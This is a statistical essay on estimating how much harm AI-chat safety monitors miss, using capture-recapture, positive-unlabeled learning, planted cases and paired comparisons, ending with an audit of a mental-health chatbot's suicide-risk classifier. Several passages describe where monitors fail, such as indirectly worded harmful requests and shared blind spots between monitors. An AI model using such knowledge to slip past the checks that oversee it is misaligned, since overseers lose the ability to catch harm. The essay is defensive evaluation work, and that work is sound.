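### How far below the ceiling recall can be

Meta publishes a "proactive rate" for Facebook and Instagram that is calculated in nearly the same way. Its *Proactive rate* page defines this as the share of all content acted on that the company found before any user reported it. If every action was correct, the rate equals T ÷ (T + C). Rosen (2021) noted in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* that the rate for hate speech had risen from 23.6% to over 97%, but that it didn't show what the company was missing.

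Facebook may have missed a very large amount of hate speech. CBS News' *Whistleblower* interview with Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, quoted a 2021 internal study which estimated that the company might act on as little as 3% to 5% of hate. Other internal documents, which CBS News published with her legal complaints, gave estimates of about 2% and under 5%. If these estimates were anywhere near right, recall was less than 5%, while its ceiling was 97%. The published excerpts don't explain how Facebook's researchers made the estimates. Rosen objected that, besides removing posts, the company limits how widely suspect ones spread, and that hate speech made up only 0.05% of views. Neither point shows how much hate speech Facebook missed, since a platform can miss most hateful posts and still have few people see them.

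The rate can also move when detection hasn't changed. Meta gives the example of spammers posting one malicious link ten million times, which would raise the rate as soon as the company recognized the link. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says the company now relies more on user reports before acting on less severe violations, which would lower the rate even if the classifiers were as good as before.

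Few users of AI chats will report anything, so the ceiling will usually be close to 100%, which rules out almost nothing. It becomes useful when victims, police or outside researchers bring cases to the company.

### Recall on cases that are already known

The confirmed reports also give an estimate of recall. Monitor A flagged 300 of the 400 reported conversations, or 75%, with a usual 95% interval of about 71% to 79%. Its true recall is 60%, well outside that interval. More reports of the same kind would narrow the interval but leave it centered near 75%.

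The estimate is too high because users reported half of A's 600 catches but only a quarter of its 400 misses. Obvious harm is easier both for A to detect and for users to recognize. In terms of odds (catches divided by misses), the relationship is:

odds on known cases = true odds × (share of catches reported ÷ share of misses reported)

For A this is 3 = 1.5 × 2. The evaluator doesn't know the final ratio but may be able to put bounds on it. If A's catches are between one and three times as likely to be reported as its misses, A's true odds are between 1 and 3, and its recall is between 50% and 75%. This range is only as reliable as the assumed bounds, but it is less misleading than the interval of 71% to 79%.

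The bias can also go the other way. If A removed conversations as soon as it flagged them, users would have little chance to report them, so A's recall on reported cases would be lower than its true recall.

An evaluator should also use the monitor's decision from before anyone told its developer about the case. *ReDence* (2026) describes a system that found 4,042 confirmed scam websites. Four widely used protection systems covered only 15% to 20% of these sites at first, and 31% to 46% a week after ReDence's developers reported them. The developers can't tell how much of the rise was due to their reports, so the later figures don't measure what the four systems would have caught unaided. Even the earlier figures describe only scams that ReDence can find, so the four systems may do better or worse on scams in general.

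### What learning from positive and unlabeled data offers

Machine-learning researchers call this problem "positive and unlabeled learning". The data consist of some known positives, here the confirmed harmful cases, and many unlabeled items that could be positive or negative. If the known positives are a random draw from all positives, the hidden ones should be spread through the monitor's ranking in the same way, so recall on the known cases estimates true recall at any threshold (Claesen, De Smet and colleagues, 2015, *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*).

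To estimate precision and the false positive rate, the evaluator also needs the share of unlabeled items that are harmful. In the example, 600 of the 999,600 unreported conversations are harmful, or 0.06%. An evaluator who knew this and assumed that A catches 75% of all harmful conversations would expect 750 catches among its 2,000 flags, a precision of 37.5%. A's real precision is 30%. Labeling a few hundred flags would be enough to expose the discrepancy and so test whether reported cases are a random draw.

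The corrections to performance measures in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2017) also require the share of positives among the unlabeled items. If some items labeled positive are actually negative, the corrections also require knowing how many.

When known cases aren't a random draw, the evaluator can weight them. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, point out that labeled positives are often the more obvious ones. They let the chance of being labeled, which they call the propensity score, depend on an item's recorded attributes. Each known positive then gets a weight of 1 ÷ its propensity score, just as a sampled label gets a weight of 1 ÷ its inclusion probability.

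Suppose half of the 1,000 harmful conversations took place in group chats, where users reported 60% of them, and half in private chats, where users reported 20%.

| | Reported | Reported and flagged by A | Share reported | Estimated total | Estimated catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 300 | 270 | 60% | 500 | 450 |
| Private chats | 100 | 30 | 20% | 500 | 150 |
| All | 400 | 300 | | 1,000 | 600 |

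Weighting brings the estimate down from 75% to the correct 60%. But nobody set the reporting probabilities, so the evaluator has to estimate them. If the evaluator guessed that users report 40% of harmful private chats when they actually report 20%, the estimated recall would be 70%.

The reports alone can't supply these percentages, because a small number of reports could mean either that there is little harm or that people seldom report it. Bekker and colleagues show that one can learn propensities from the data only with further assumptions, such as that they depend on fewer attributes than harmfulness does. *A Stochastic Model for Estimating the Number of Offenders and Targets* (Pihur, 2022) proposes a probability model for the share of affected Snapchat users who never report, but the model's output also depends on assumptions about people who left no record. A survey asking users whether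 they reported the last harmful message they received would be more direct, although people may misremember.

Weighting also fails if reporting depends on something no field records, such as how subtle a threat is.

### Estimating the total from overlaps

Capture-recapture is a method for counting wild animals. Biologists catch and mark some of the fish in a lake, release them, and later catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the lake's fish. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) traces the method to work by Petersen in 1896 and Lincoln in 1930. Researchers have since used it on many kinds of incomplete lists. *Fishing for phishes* (2007), for example, applied it to two major lists of phishing sites.

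Here A's catches are the first batch and B's are the second:

estimated total = A's catches × B's catches ÷ catches in common = 600 × 500 ÷ 350 = 857

A's estimated recall is 600 / 857, or 70%. This equals the share of B's catches that A also caught, 350 out of 500. Chapman's formula for the estimated total is less biased when the overlap is small. It adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result, which here gives 857 again.

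*A three-source capture-recapture estimate of the number of new HIV diagnoses* gives four assumptions behind the method. Cases must be matched correctly across lists, the population must not change between lists, the lists must be independent, and every case must have the same chance of appearing on a given list. A company can meet the first two by running both monitors on the same conversations, but the other two rarely hold for monitors.

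If A and B were independent, B would catch half of the cases A catches, just as it catches half of all harmful cases, and the overlap would be 600 × 500 / 1,000 = 300 cases. The actual overlap is 350. Because the method divides by the overlap, this lowers its estimate of the total from 1,000 to about 857. The monitors caught 750 different cases between them, so the method estimates that both missed 107, when they actually missed 250.

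The extra overlap can occur without any link between the monitors. Suppose 500 of the harmful conversations are overt and 500 are subtle. A catches 425 of the overt ones and 175 of the subtle ones, and B catches 350 and 150. If the monitors are independent within each group, both will catch the same 297.5 overt cases and 52.5 subtle ones on average, or 350 in all. If an evaluator could tell the groups apart, they could apply the formula to each and get 500 both times. But they would need to sort the cases by a feature that tracks what makes them hard to catch.

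Shared training data or shared base models increase the overlap further. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine language models used as judges made such correlated errors that the panel was worth about two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test. Lists from several AI monitors could therefore agree closely and still miss many harmful cases.

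Agarwal and colleagues reject capture-recapture for moderation. They discuss wrongful removals, where the two lists would be errors found by audits and errors found by appeals. They consider the estimate useless because obvious errors are more likely to appear on both lists and the chance of appearing varies so much between cases. The same argument applies to missed harm. It is a convincing reason to reject the estimate, but the overlap can still provide a bound. If the evaluator is confident that A and B tend to catch the same cases, then the total is at least 857 and A's recall is at most 70%, apart from sampling error. This is tighter than the 75% ceiling from known misses, although that ceiling needs no assumption about how the monitors are related.

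The confidence has to come from knowing how the monitors work. If developers built B specifically to catch what A misses, the overlap might be only 200 cases. The formula would give a total of 1,500 and put A's recall at 40%, which is far too low. Labeling errors also raise the estimated total. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) shows this for a case where one list is complete and false items in the other multiply the estimate by the reciprocal of that second list's precision. If B's list also contained 125 false items that were not on A's, the estimate would rise from 857 to 1,071, which is closer to the truth only because two errors partly cancel.

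An evaluator can also report a range. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) proposes limiting how strong the dependence between lists can be. For two monitors, one measure of dependence is the odds that B catches a case A caught, divided by the odds that B catches a case A missed. This ratio is 1 if the monitors are independent. The estimated number of cases that both missed is 107 times the ratio, so if the ratio is between 1 and 4, the estimated total is between 857 and 1,179 and A's recall is between 51% and 70%. The true ratio in the example is 2.3.

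### What more lists can repair

A third list lets the evaluator measure some of the dependence. The user reports can serve as one:

| Caught by | Reported | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Both monitors | 200 | 150 |
| Only A | 100 | 150 |
| Only B | 50 | 100 |
| Neither | 50 | Unknown (really 200) |

Among the reported cases, the evaluator can count all four combinations of A and B, including the 50 cases that neither caught. The ratio from the previous paragraph is (200 × 50) ÷ (100 × 50), or 2. The standard approach assumes the ratio is also 2 among the unreported cases. The number of unreported cases that neither caught is then 2 × 150 × 100 ÷ 150 = 200, which gives a total of 1,000 and the correct recall of 60%.

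The estimate is exactly right only because the invented counts satisfy the assumption. If users had reported 60 of the cases that only B caught, instead of 50, and 40 of those that neither caught, the same formula would give a total of 910 and a recall of 66%.

The evaluator could instead assume that A and B are independent among unreported cases, which gives a total of 900, or that A and user reports are independent among the cases B missed, which gives 875. All of these models reproduce the seven known counts exactly, so the evaluator can't tell from the data which is right.

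With real data, models that fit equally well can give very different totals. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) combined lists of problem drug users in England from treatment services, arrests and probation, which together contained 192,551 people. Four models fitted the data perfectly and gave totals of 288,000, 373,000, 404,000 and 927,000. The usual rules for choosing a model lead to the last figure, which experts considered impossible. Adding a fourth list, from prisons, raised the best-fitting estimate to 1.6 million.

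One problem was that agencies referred people to each other, so someone could appear on two lists without two agencies having found them independently. Companies also pass cases between sources. If staff add confirmed user reports to A's training data or blocklist, A will catch similar cases partly because users reported the first ones, and the overlap between A's cases and the user reports will grow. The evaluator should use A's original decisions and find out which sources pass cases to which.

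Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) argue in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that every such estimate needs an untestable assumption about how the unseen cases relate to the seen ones. They recommend giving no estimate if the analyst can't justify such an assumption for the data. Giving no estimate seems right for most sets of monitors, and the evaluator should report the ceiling or a range instead.

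If one of the lists is a random sample, which epidemiologists call an anchor stream, it is independent of the other lists by design. The method then amounts to random sampling, and the other lists help make the estimate more precise.

### Planted cases

A planted case is a harmful example, written or generated, that an evaluator runs through a monitor. Monitor A flagged 180 of the 200 planted conversations, so its recall on them is 90%, with an interval of about 85% to 93%. The interval accounts for chance variation among cases like these, but not for any difference between them and harmful conversations in live use.

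In this example, existing records are enough to show that the planted cases are easier for A to catch than the live ones. If A caught 90% of live harm, its 600 catches would mean there were about 667 harmful conversations in total, but A, B and users have already found 800 between them.

How easy they are can depend on who wrote them. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and bullying, using 2,332 generated cases, about half of them harmful. Three language models wrote cases to the same policy. The service caught 93.6% of the harmful cases by Claude, 89.5% of those by Gemini and 67.9% of those by Qwen. The Qwen set had only 28 harmful cases, so its interval runs from 49% to 82%. It was also entirely in English, and the service did somewhat worse on English than on the other languages tested. Still, a test with cases from Claude alone would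 have looked much better than one with cases from Qwen alone, and nothing in the study shows which is closer to what people write. Tuzhykov had planned a set written by people but ran out of time. (The company that commissioned the study was working for the vendor of the service.)

Comparing groups of messages within such a set can be more useful than the overall figure. The service caught 95% of messages from perpetrators but only 64% of messages in which a third party reported ongoing harm. A gap that large gives the vendor something specific to investigate, although these messages were sent without the settings the vendor offers for reports of harm.

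Planting cases in live traffic, instead of sending them straight to the classifier, also tests the rest of the system. It can show whether the monitor fails to receive conversations from a new app or reviewers dismiss correct flags, provided reviewers can't recognize the planted cases. The company needs a private record of these cases so that staff can remove them from prevalence figures and avoid acting against the evaluator's accounts.

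To check whether planted cases are realistic, the evaluator can mix them with confirmed live cases of the same kind and ask reviewers to tell them apart. The evaluator can also compare the monitor's recall on the two groups. If recall is clearly higher on the planted cases, they are too easy. Similar recall is only mildly reassuring, because the comparison includes only live cases that someone found.

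Planted cases work well for checking whether an update has made a monitor worse, because the old and new versions can be tested on the same cases. Small differences in their results may still be noise. In Tuzhykov's study, the decision on 3.2% of cases differed in at least one of three runs of the same version, which would be about 6 cases in a set of 200.

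## Comparing two monitors fairly

A company choosing between two monitors doesn't have to know the recall of either one. If both monitors read the same conversations, the unknown total of harmful cases is the same for both, and it cancels when the evaluator divides one recall by the other:

relative recall = (C's catches ÷ total) ÷ (A's catches ÷ total) = C's catches ÷ A's catches

In the invented population, monitor C catches 650 harmful conversations and monitor A catches 600, so C's relative recall is 650 / 600, or 1.08. Reviewers can calculate this ratio by labeling only the conversations that at least one monitor flagged.

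Medical researchers worked this out for screening tests because doctors rarely biopsy people who test negative. In *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests*, Van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof (2021) credit the result to Schatzkin and colleagues, who showed in 1987 that two tests can be compared by confirming only the positive results. Margaret Pepe and Todd Alonzo developed the approach further in 2001. The same cancellation works for false positives. A has 1,400 false positives and C has 1,350, so C's false positive rate is 0.96 times A's.

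### The interval and the paired test

Since both monitors read the same conversations, the evaluator can sort the harmful ones by who caught them:

| | Flagged by C | Not flagged by C |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by A | 380 | 220 |
| Not flagged by A | 270 | Unknown (really 130) |

To get a 95% interval, the evaluator multiplies and divides the relative recall by

e^(1.96 × √((only A + only C) ÷ (A's catches × C's catches)))

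Here the square root is √(490 ÷ 390,000), or 0.035, and the interval runs from 1.01 to 1.16.

McNemar's test checks whether the difference could be chance. If the monitors were equally good, a harmful case that only one of them caught would be as likely to be A's as C's. The test statistic is

z = (only C − only A) ÷ √(only A + only C) = 50 ÷ √490 = 2.26

which gives a p-value of about 0.02. C is very likely the better monitor, although the evaluator still has no idea whether the two recalls are 65% and 60% or 6.5% and 6%.

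Software often offers several versions of the test. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared five of them in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. They advise against the exact version and the one with a "continuity correction", which both miss too many real differences. The plain formula above had an error rate over the nominal 5% fairly often, but never over 5.4%. The "mid-p" version never exceeded 5% and was almost as powerful. The choice matters most for rare policies. In one of their examples, with 7 disagreements of one kind and 1 of the other, the exact test gave a p-value of 0.070 and the mid-p test gave 0.039.

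Using the same traffic for both monitors makes the comparison much more precise. If the company had run each monitor on a separate million conversations and found the same 600 and 650 catches, the interval would be 0.97 to 1.21, too wide to tell which monitor is better.

Even with shared traffic, the evaluator was a little lucky to get a clear answer. To detect a split in the ratio of 270 to 220 four times out of five, they would need around 750 harmful cases that only one monitor caught, which would take about 50% more traffic. *Sample size calculations for comparative studies of medical tests* (Alonzo, Moskowitz and Pepe, 2002) adapts sample-size formulas to studies that confirm only positive results.

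### Running the comparison

A fair comparison goes roughly like this:

1. Run both monitors on the same conversations from the same period.
2. Set the thresholds so that both flag the same number of conversations, or have the same false positive rate.
3. Merge the two lists of flags, remove duplicates, shuffle them, and hide from reviewers which monitor flagged what.
4. Label the conversations that only one monitor flagged, and a random sample of those that both flagged.
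5. Calculate the relative recall, its interval and McNemar's test.

The second step is needed because any monitor can catch more harm by flagging more conversations. When both monitors flag 2,000 conversations, the one with more catches has higher recall, higher precision and fewer false positives, so choosing it involves no trade-off. On live traffic, equal numbers of flags also mean nearly equal false positive rates (0.140% for A and 0.135% for C), because almost every conversation is harmless. This isn't true of a test set that is half harmful. If one monitor gives only a yes or no, the evaluator can adjust the other's threshold until both flag the same number.

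Evaluators who match monitors' false positive rates should do it on live traffic. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that use a language model's internal signals to spot jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around the model's safety training). They set thresholds to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless prompts. On harmless prompts from real users, a detector called MTK flagged 12% to 27%, depending on the language model. With Llama-2, MTK flagged 23.6% and a simpler detector flagged 19.8%, so a comparison "at 5%" would have allowed MTK about a fifth more false flags.

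The choice of harmless prompts can change which monitor performs better. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared monitors that read a model's activations with a simple alternative that counts the model's own refusal as a flag. The activation monitors did better when their thresholds were set to limit false alarms on harmless prompts with alarming words. At that threshold, one of them flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, while the model refused only 4%. When the thresholds were set on the jailbreak-style prompts instead, the activation monitors did worse than refusal.

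Sometimes the evaluator can't match the monitors, such as when both give only a yes or no. For a test that catches more disease but also raises more false alarms, *Comparing dichotomous screening tests* proposes reporting the number of extra false positives per extra true positive, with a confidence interval. Suppose C flagged 3,000 conversations and caught 700. Compared with A, it would have 900 more false flags and 100 more catches, or nine extra false flags for each extra catch. The company can decide whether that is worth the reviewers' time. The ratio applies only to traffic with the same prevalence, so if harm were half as common, the ratio would be about 18.

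### When there are too many flags to label

Suppose that A and C both flagged the same 700 conversations, 380 of them harmful, and that each flagged another 1,300 on its own. McNemar's test uses only the conversations that one monitor flagged and the other didn't, so labeling those 2,600 is enough to show which monitor is better. Relative recall also depends on how many of the shared flags are harmful, but only weakly. Labeling a random sample of 100 of the 700 shared flags would usually be enough to estimate relative recall to within 0.01.

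If 2,600 labels are too many, the evaluator can sample. With 500 labels from each monitor's 1,300 solo flags, the difference in catches has a standard error of about 25, when the true difference is 50. Using the same 1,000 labels on separate random samples from each monitor's full list of 2,000 flags would give a standard error of about 51. Matching the first design would then take around 2,300 labels. (These figures concern only the difference on these million conversations. Allowing for chance variation between one period's traffic and the next raises the first standard error to about 33, which is too large to tell A and C apart.)

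Schnabel, Frazier and colleagues (2016), in *Unbiased Comparative Evaluation of Ranking Functions*, derive the general version of this rule for search systems. Each item has a weight in each system's score. For a monitor's catches, the weight is 1 if the monitor flagged the item and 0 if it didn't. For a ranking, the weight shrinks further down the list. The estimate is

difference = average over sampled items of label × (weight in C − weight in A) ÷ draw chance

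and the sampling is most efficient when

draw chance ∝ label × |weight in C − weight in A|

Items that both systems treat alike don't affect the difference between them, so the best design never samples those items. Nobody knows the labels in advance, so Schnabel and colleagues replace them with a rough guess based on rank. As with the scores in the section on sampling, a bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. If the guess is a probability of harm, its square root works better than the probability itself.

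In tests on TREC-8 runs and synthetic data, the method generally needed no more than half as many judgments as earlier sampling rules. One of those rules sampled each document according to its average weight in the two systems, which wasted judgments on documents that both systems ranked the same.

The same approach extends to several monitors. To rank several systems, Schnabel and colleagues compare each one with the average of them all. Their formula, applied to the flags of four monitors, gives the highest chance of being labeled to conversations that two flagged and two didn't. Conversations on which the monitors split three to one get 87% of that chance, and unanimous ones get none.

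Labels chosen this way work poorly for evaluating a fifth monitor, which may catch conversations that had no chance of being selected. Schnabel and colleagues suggest adding a small constant to every conversation's chance of being selected. A larger constant makes the labels more reusable but the current comparison less precise.

Labeling more flags from whichever monitor seems to be winning can be unfair to the other monitor. Li and Kanoulas (2017), in *Active Sampling for Large-scale Information Retrieval Evaluation*, point out that search researchers have built methods like this, which find many relevant documents but are unfair to systems that look weaker early on. Their own method also favors the leading systems when choosing documents, but it draws the documents at random and divides each label by its inclusion probability, which removes the unfairness. Outside search, *All models are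 wrong, some are useful* (2024) describes a 2012 method by Sawade and colleagues for comparing two predictive models within a fixed labeling budget.

### Labels and thresholds that favor one side

If reviewers have labeled only A's flags, the evaluator sees 600 catches for A and 380 for C, so C's recall relative to A's appears to be 0.63 instead of 1.08. The leave-out test can reveal this problem, but fixing it requires labeling the flags that only C raised. An LLM judge that shares a base model with one of the monitors can similarly bias the labels, so people should check a sample of its decisions on the flags unique to each monitor.

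Labeling every flagged case may not be enough to compare two monitors' full rankings fairly. Glueck, Lamb and colleagues (2009), in *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests*, modeled a trial in which patients got a biopsy only if they scored above a cutoff on either of two tests or later developed symptoms. Of the people with the disease, 34% scored above the worse test's cutoff and only 8% above the better test's, so the worse test had selected most of the cases that doctors confirmed. The worse test's area under the ROC curve (a measure of ranking quality, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) appeared to be 0.82 but was really 0.64, while the better test's appeared to be 0.75 but was really 0.70. The analysis significantly favored the worse test in 71% of simulated trials and never significantly favored the better one.

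Setting both tests to the same false positive rate would have kept the comparison from favoring the worse one. When each flags 18% of healthy people, the worse test catches 34% of disease cases and the better test catches 43%. If doctors did confirmatory testing on everyone flagged at those settings, the comparison would favor the better test. For monitors, this means comparing how many harmful cases each one catches at thresholds that give equal false positive rates, and using only scores high enough that reviewers labeled every case or a random sample.

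Thresholds can also be unfair if a developer chose them using the test labels. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured the effect with data from 44,503 people who had filled in a depression questionnaire. They drew 1,000 random samples of each of several sizes and picked the cutoff that gave the best results in each sample. This overstated sensitivity by an average of 6.4 percentage points in samples of 100 people, about 10 of them depressed, and by 1.8 points in samples of 1,000. A cutoff fixed in advance did not have this bias.

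A head start of 6 points would be larger than the real gap of 5 points between A and C. The evaluator should therefore have both developers freeze their thresholds, prompts and model versions before anyone labels the test traffic. It is still fine to adjust a threshold on that traffic so that the monitor flags exactly 2,000 conversations, because this uses no labels.

### Gains that hide losses

The monitor that catches more harm overall may catch less of some kinds. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, took 647 harmful requests and had each one written in three ways, from indirect to blunt. Every monitor had a threshold that flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real users. Two of the monitors did as follows:

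| Wording | Llama Guard 3 | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 94% | 76% |
| Direct | 77% | 74% |
| Indirect | 15% | 59% |

On a test set that mixes blunt and indirect requests, Llama Guard 3 catches more if fewer than about 29% of the requests are indirect, and gpt-oss-safeguard catches more otherwise. Many test sets consist mostly of blunt requests, but people who want to avoid detection have a reason to be indirect.

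The remedy is to calculate relative recall separately for each category. The evaluator should choose the categories before seeing the results, because with twenty categories, one or two will probably show a reversal by chance.

Chats with an AI model can usefully be split by whether the model answered or refused the request. Karne found that every monitor caught a larger share of the refused requests than of the answered ones. On indirect requests, the share was between 1.1 and 6.4 times as large. A monitor could therefore win a comparison mainly by catching requests the model had already refused, which prevents nothing. This split takes little extra work because the conversation logs show what the model did.

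Severity needs its own comparison too. Suppose reviewers also graded how serious each harmful conversation was:

| Harmful cases | Both | Only A | Only C | Relative recall of C | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 20 | 25 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.91 |
| All others | 360 | 195 | 260 | 1.12 | 1.04 to 1.20 |
| All | 380 | 220 | 270 | 1.08 | 1.01 to 1.16 |

C's overall gain comes from catching more of the less serious cases, and switching to C would mean catching a third fewer of the severe ones. The company could weight cases by severity, but the result would depend on the weights. C would still score higher than A if a severe case counted twice as much as any other, but if it counted ten times as much, C's score would be 0.92 times A's.

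A rule set in advance is easier to defend. Medical trials often require a new test to be "noninferior", meaning the lower limit of the interval for its relative sensitivity must be above a chosen margin such as 0.9. C clearly fails that rule on severe cases. But a monitor just as good as A could fail too, because the company would need roughly nine times as many severe cases to bring the lower limit above 0.9. The evaluator can collect severe cases over a longer period or add planted ones. Until the answer is clear, the company can keep A running alongside C for severe harm.

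### When a live monitor changes the traffic

The comparison so far assumes that neither monitor affects the conversations it reads. If A is already live and blocks what it flags, it biases the logs used to compare the two. A conversation that A cut off after two messages may be missing a third that C would have flagged. Users whom A has blocked may give up or rephrase their requests until A no longer flags them. The remaining harm then consists largely of what A misses, which makes C look better than it is.

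The cleanest solution is to record both monitors' flags for a while without acting on them, but this is hard to justify when the harm is serious. The company could instead randomly assign users to have either A or C live. It then can't simply compare how many cases each monitor catches, because the two groups may no longer contain the same amount of harm.

The IMPROVE trial, which van de Ven and colleagues reanalyzed, randomly assigned women to cervical screening with a sample they took themselves or one taken by their doctor. In the self-sampling group 93% returned a sample, compared with 77% in the other group. Self-sampling found serious disease in 0.96% of the women tested and doctors' samples found it in 0.72%, a ratio of 1.33. This ratio may overstate how much better the self-sampling test is, because women who avoid screening tend to be at higher risk and more of them may have been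 tested in the self-sampling group.

But the trial also gave women who tested positive the other test. Of 72 women whose disease self-sampling had found, 69 also tested positive on the doctor's sample. Of 41 whose disease the doctor's sample had found, 39 tested positive on the self-sample. Van de Ven and colleagues combine these shares into an estimate that doesn't require equal amounts of disease in the two groups. For monitors it is:

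relative recall of C = share of A's catches that C also catches ÷ share of C's catches that A also catches

For the trial, the formula gives 95.1% ÷ 95.8%, or 0.99, so the two tests were about equally sensitive. For A and C on shared traffic, it gives (380/600) ÷ (380/650), or 1.08, as before. If C's presence deterred half the harmful conversations in its group, C might have only 325 catches, 190 of which A would also catch. Comparing 325 with 600 would make C look far worse than A, but the formula would still give 1.08.

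This design needs more traffic. Van de Ven and colleagues estimate that it takes about twice as many people as giving everyone both tests. It also assumes that each test works as well in its own group as it would in the whole population. That is reasonable for a medical test, but it fails for monitors if users learn to evade the live one. An evaluator can check for this by silently running both monitors on everything in both groups and calculating relative recall within each. If users are adapting, C's recall relative to A's will be higher in the group where A is live than in the group where C is live. In that case, the most reliable data come from the first few days after random assignment, before users have had time to learn.

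### Harm that both monitors miss

Relative recall is the same whether the two monitors catch most of the harm or very little of it:

| Total harmful conversations | A's recall | C's recall | Relative recall | Reduction in misses from switching to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 65% | 1.08 | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 6% | 6.5% | 1.08 | 0.5% |

In the second case, the choice between A and C hardly matters, and the company needs a different kind of monitor.

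Karne's results suggest that large shared blind spots are common. The model refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were worded more softly. The best of seven monitors missed 153 of these requests, and the worst missed 321. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Combining two monitors by flagging any request that either one flagged never beat the best single monitor when the total false positive rate was held at 1%.

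Labeling a random sample of the conversations that neither monitor flagged would give an estimate of how many harmful ones both missed. The comparison has already identified 870 harmful conversations. A and C left 996,700 conversations unflagged, 130 of them harmful. A sample of 10,000 would most likely contain one harmful conversation. If it did, we could say with 95% confidence that both monitors missed at most about 470, so recall would be at least 48% for C and 45% for A.

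## A worked case: auditing a suicide-risk classifier on 20,000 conversations

One published audit has several of the problems described so far. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, looked for missed signs of suicide risk and self-harm in 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The audit reports a failure rate of 0.38%. The psychiatrist Insel (2026), in *Chatbot Safety*, called the data reassuring but noted that nobody knows what the audit's LLM judge missed.

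The audit gives enough detail for a reader to work out figures that it doesn't headline. Some of them are much less favorable.

### Two layers, two kinds of miss

Ash responds to risk in two ways. Slingshot trained the chatbot to detect risk and reply with crisis resources, such as a suicide hotline number. A separate classifier runs on the user's messages but not the chatbot's replies. Its first stage flags possibly relevant messages, favoring recall, and a slower language model then checks them. If the second stage confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources, regardless of the chatbot's reply.

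The system fails only when both the classifier and the chatbot fail. One user had a private code of shapes and colors for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When later messages used only the code, the classifier missed them, but the chatbot interpreted the code correctly and gave crisis resources. Slingshot needs to know how often the classifier fails as well as how often the whole system does, because a low-recall classifier leaves most of the risk detection to the chatbot, and the next version of the chatbot may be worse at it.

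### From 20,000 conversations to three failures

The sample was 10,000 random conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to let researchers use their data. An LLM judge read each conversation four times. A September conversation counted as flagged if the judge flagged it in at least one of the four readings, and a December conversation if it did so in at least three. Two clinical psychologists then read every conversation that the judge had flagged and the classifier had not, and a third settled disagreements.

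| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Also caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Left for clinicians to read | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| No crisis resources from the chatbot either | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The stricter rule in December cut the clinicians' reading by three quarters and raised the share of reviewed conversations they confirmed as at-risk from 16% to 51%. But at-risk conversations that got only one or two votes in December never reached a clinician, so the two months aren't comparable. Counting how many of September's 45 confirmed cases had fewer than three votes could show how much this matters.

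All three failures involved self-harm and none involved suicide. In one, the user's last message was only "SH". In another, the chatbot got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no hotline number. In the third, it talked the user out of an urge to self-harm without mentioning crisis resources, and the user later left a grateful comment. Stamatis and colleagues describe the three more as edge cases than as true misses. That may be a fair clinical opinion, but under the audit's own rule, a case was a failure if the user got no crisis resources. An evaluator who excuses failures after reading them should also reread the 77 successes, because some may have been poor replies that included a hotline number.

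The chatbot gave resources in 77 of the 80 confirmed cases, or 96%, with an exact 95% interval of 89% to 99%. This figure covers only cases that the classifier missed and the judge found. All three failures were in September and none were in December, but this is weak evidence of improvement because three failures spread at random among the 80 cases would all fall in September about 17% of the time.

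### The classifier's recall

In September the classifier caught 300 of the conversations in the judge's pool and missed 45 confirmed cases. If all 300 were real, its recall within that pool was 300 / 345, or 87%. The December figure is 156 / 191, or 82%. Both are upper limits, because clinicians never read the 456 conversations that the classifier caught. Any false flags among them would lower recall:

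| Share of the classifier's catches that were real | September recall | December recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 87% | 82% |
| 75% | 83% | 77% |
| 50% | 77% | 69% |
| 25% | 63% | 53% |

Medical researchers call a similar shortcut "discrepant resolution". They run a better third test only on the cases where two tests disagree, and assume that the two tests are right whenever they agree. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives special attention to the problems with this practice. Clinicians in the Ash audit checked even less, since they read only the conversations that the judge had flagged and the classifier hadn't.

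A revised version of the paper allows a tighter estimate because it adds a random sample of 600 conversations, six of which were at risk. That 1% rate implies about 200 at-risk conversations in 20,000, with a 95% interval of 74 to 433. The classifier missed at least 80, so if there were 200, it caught at most 120, for a recall of at most about 60%. If there were 433, the top of the interval, its recall was at most 82%.

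The sample also makes it unlikely that all 456 catches were real. If they were, there would be at least 536 at-risk conversations, and a random sample of 600 would contain about 16 of them. The chance of finding six or fewer would be well under 1%.

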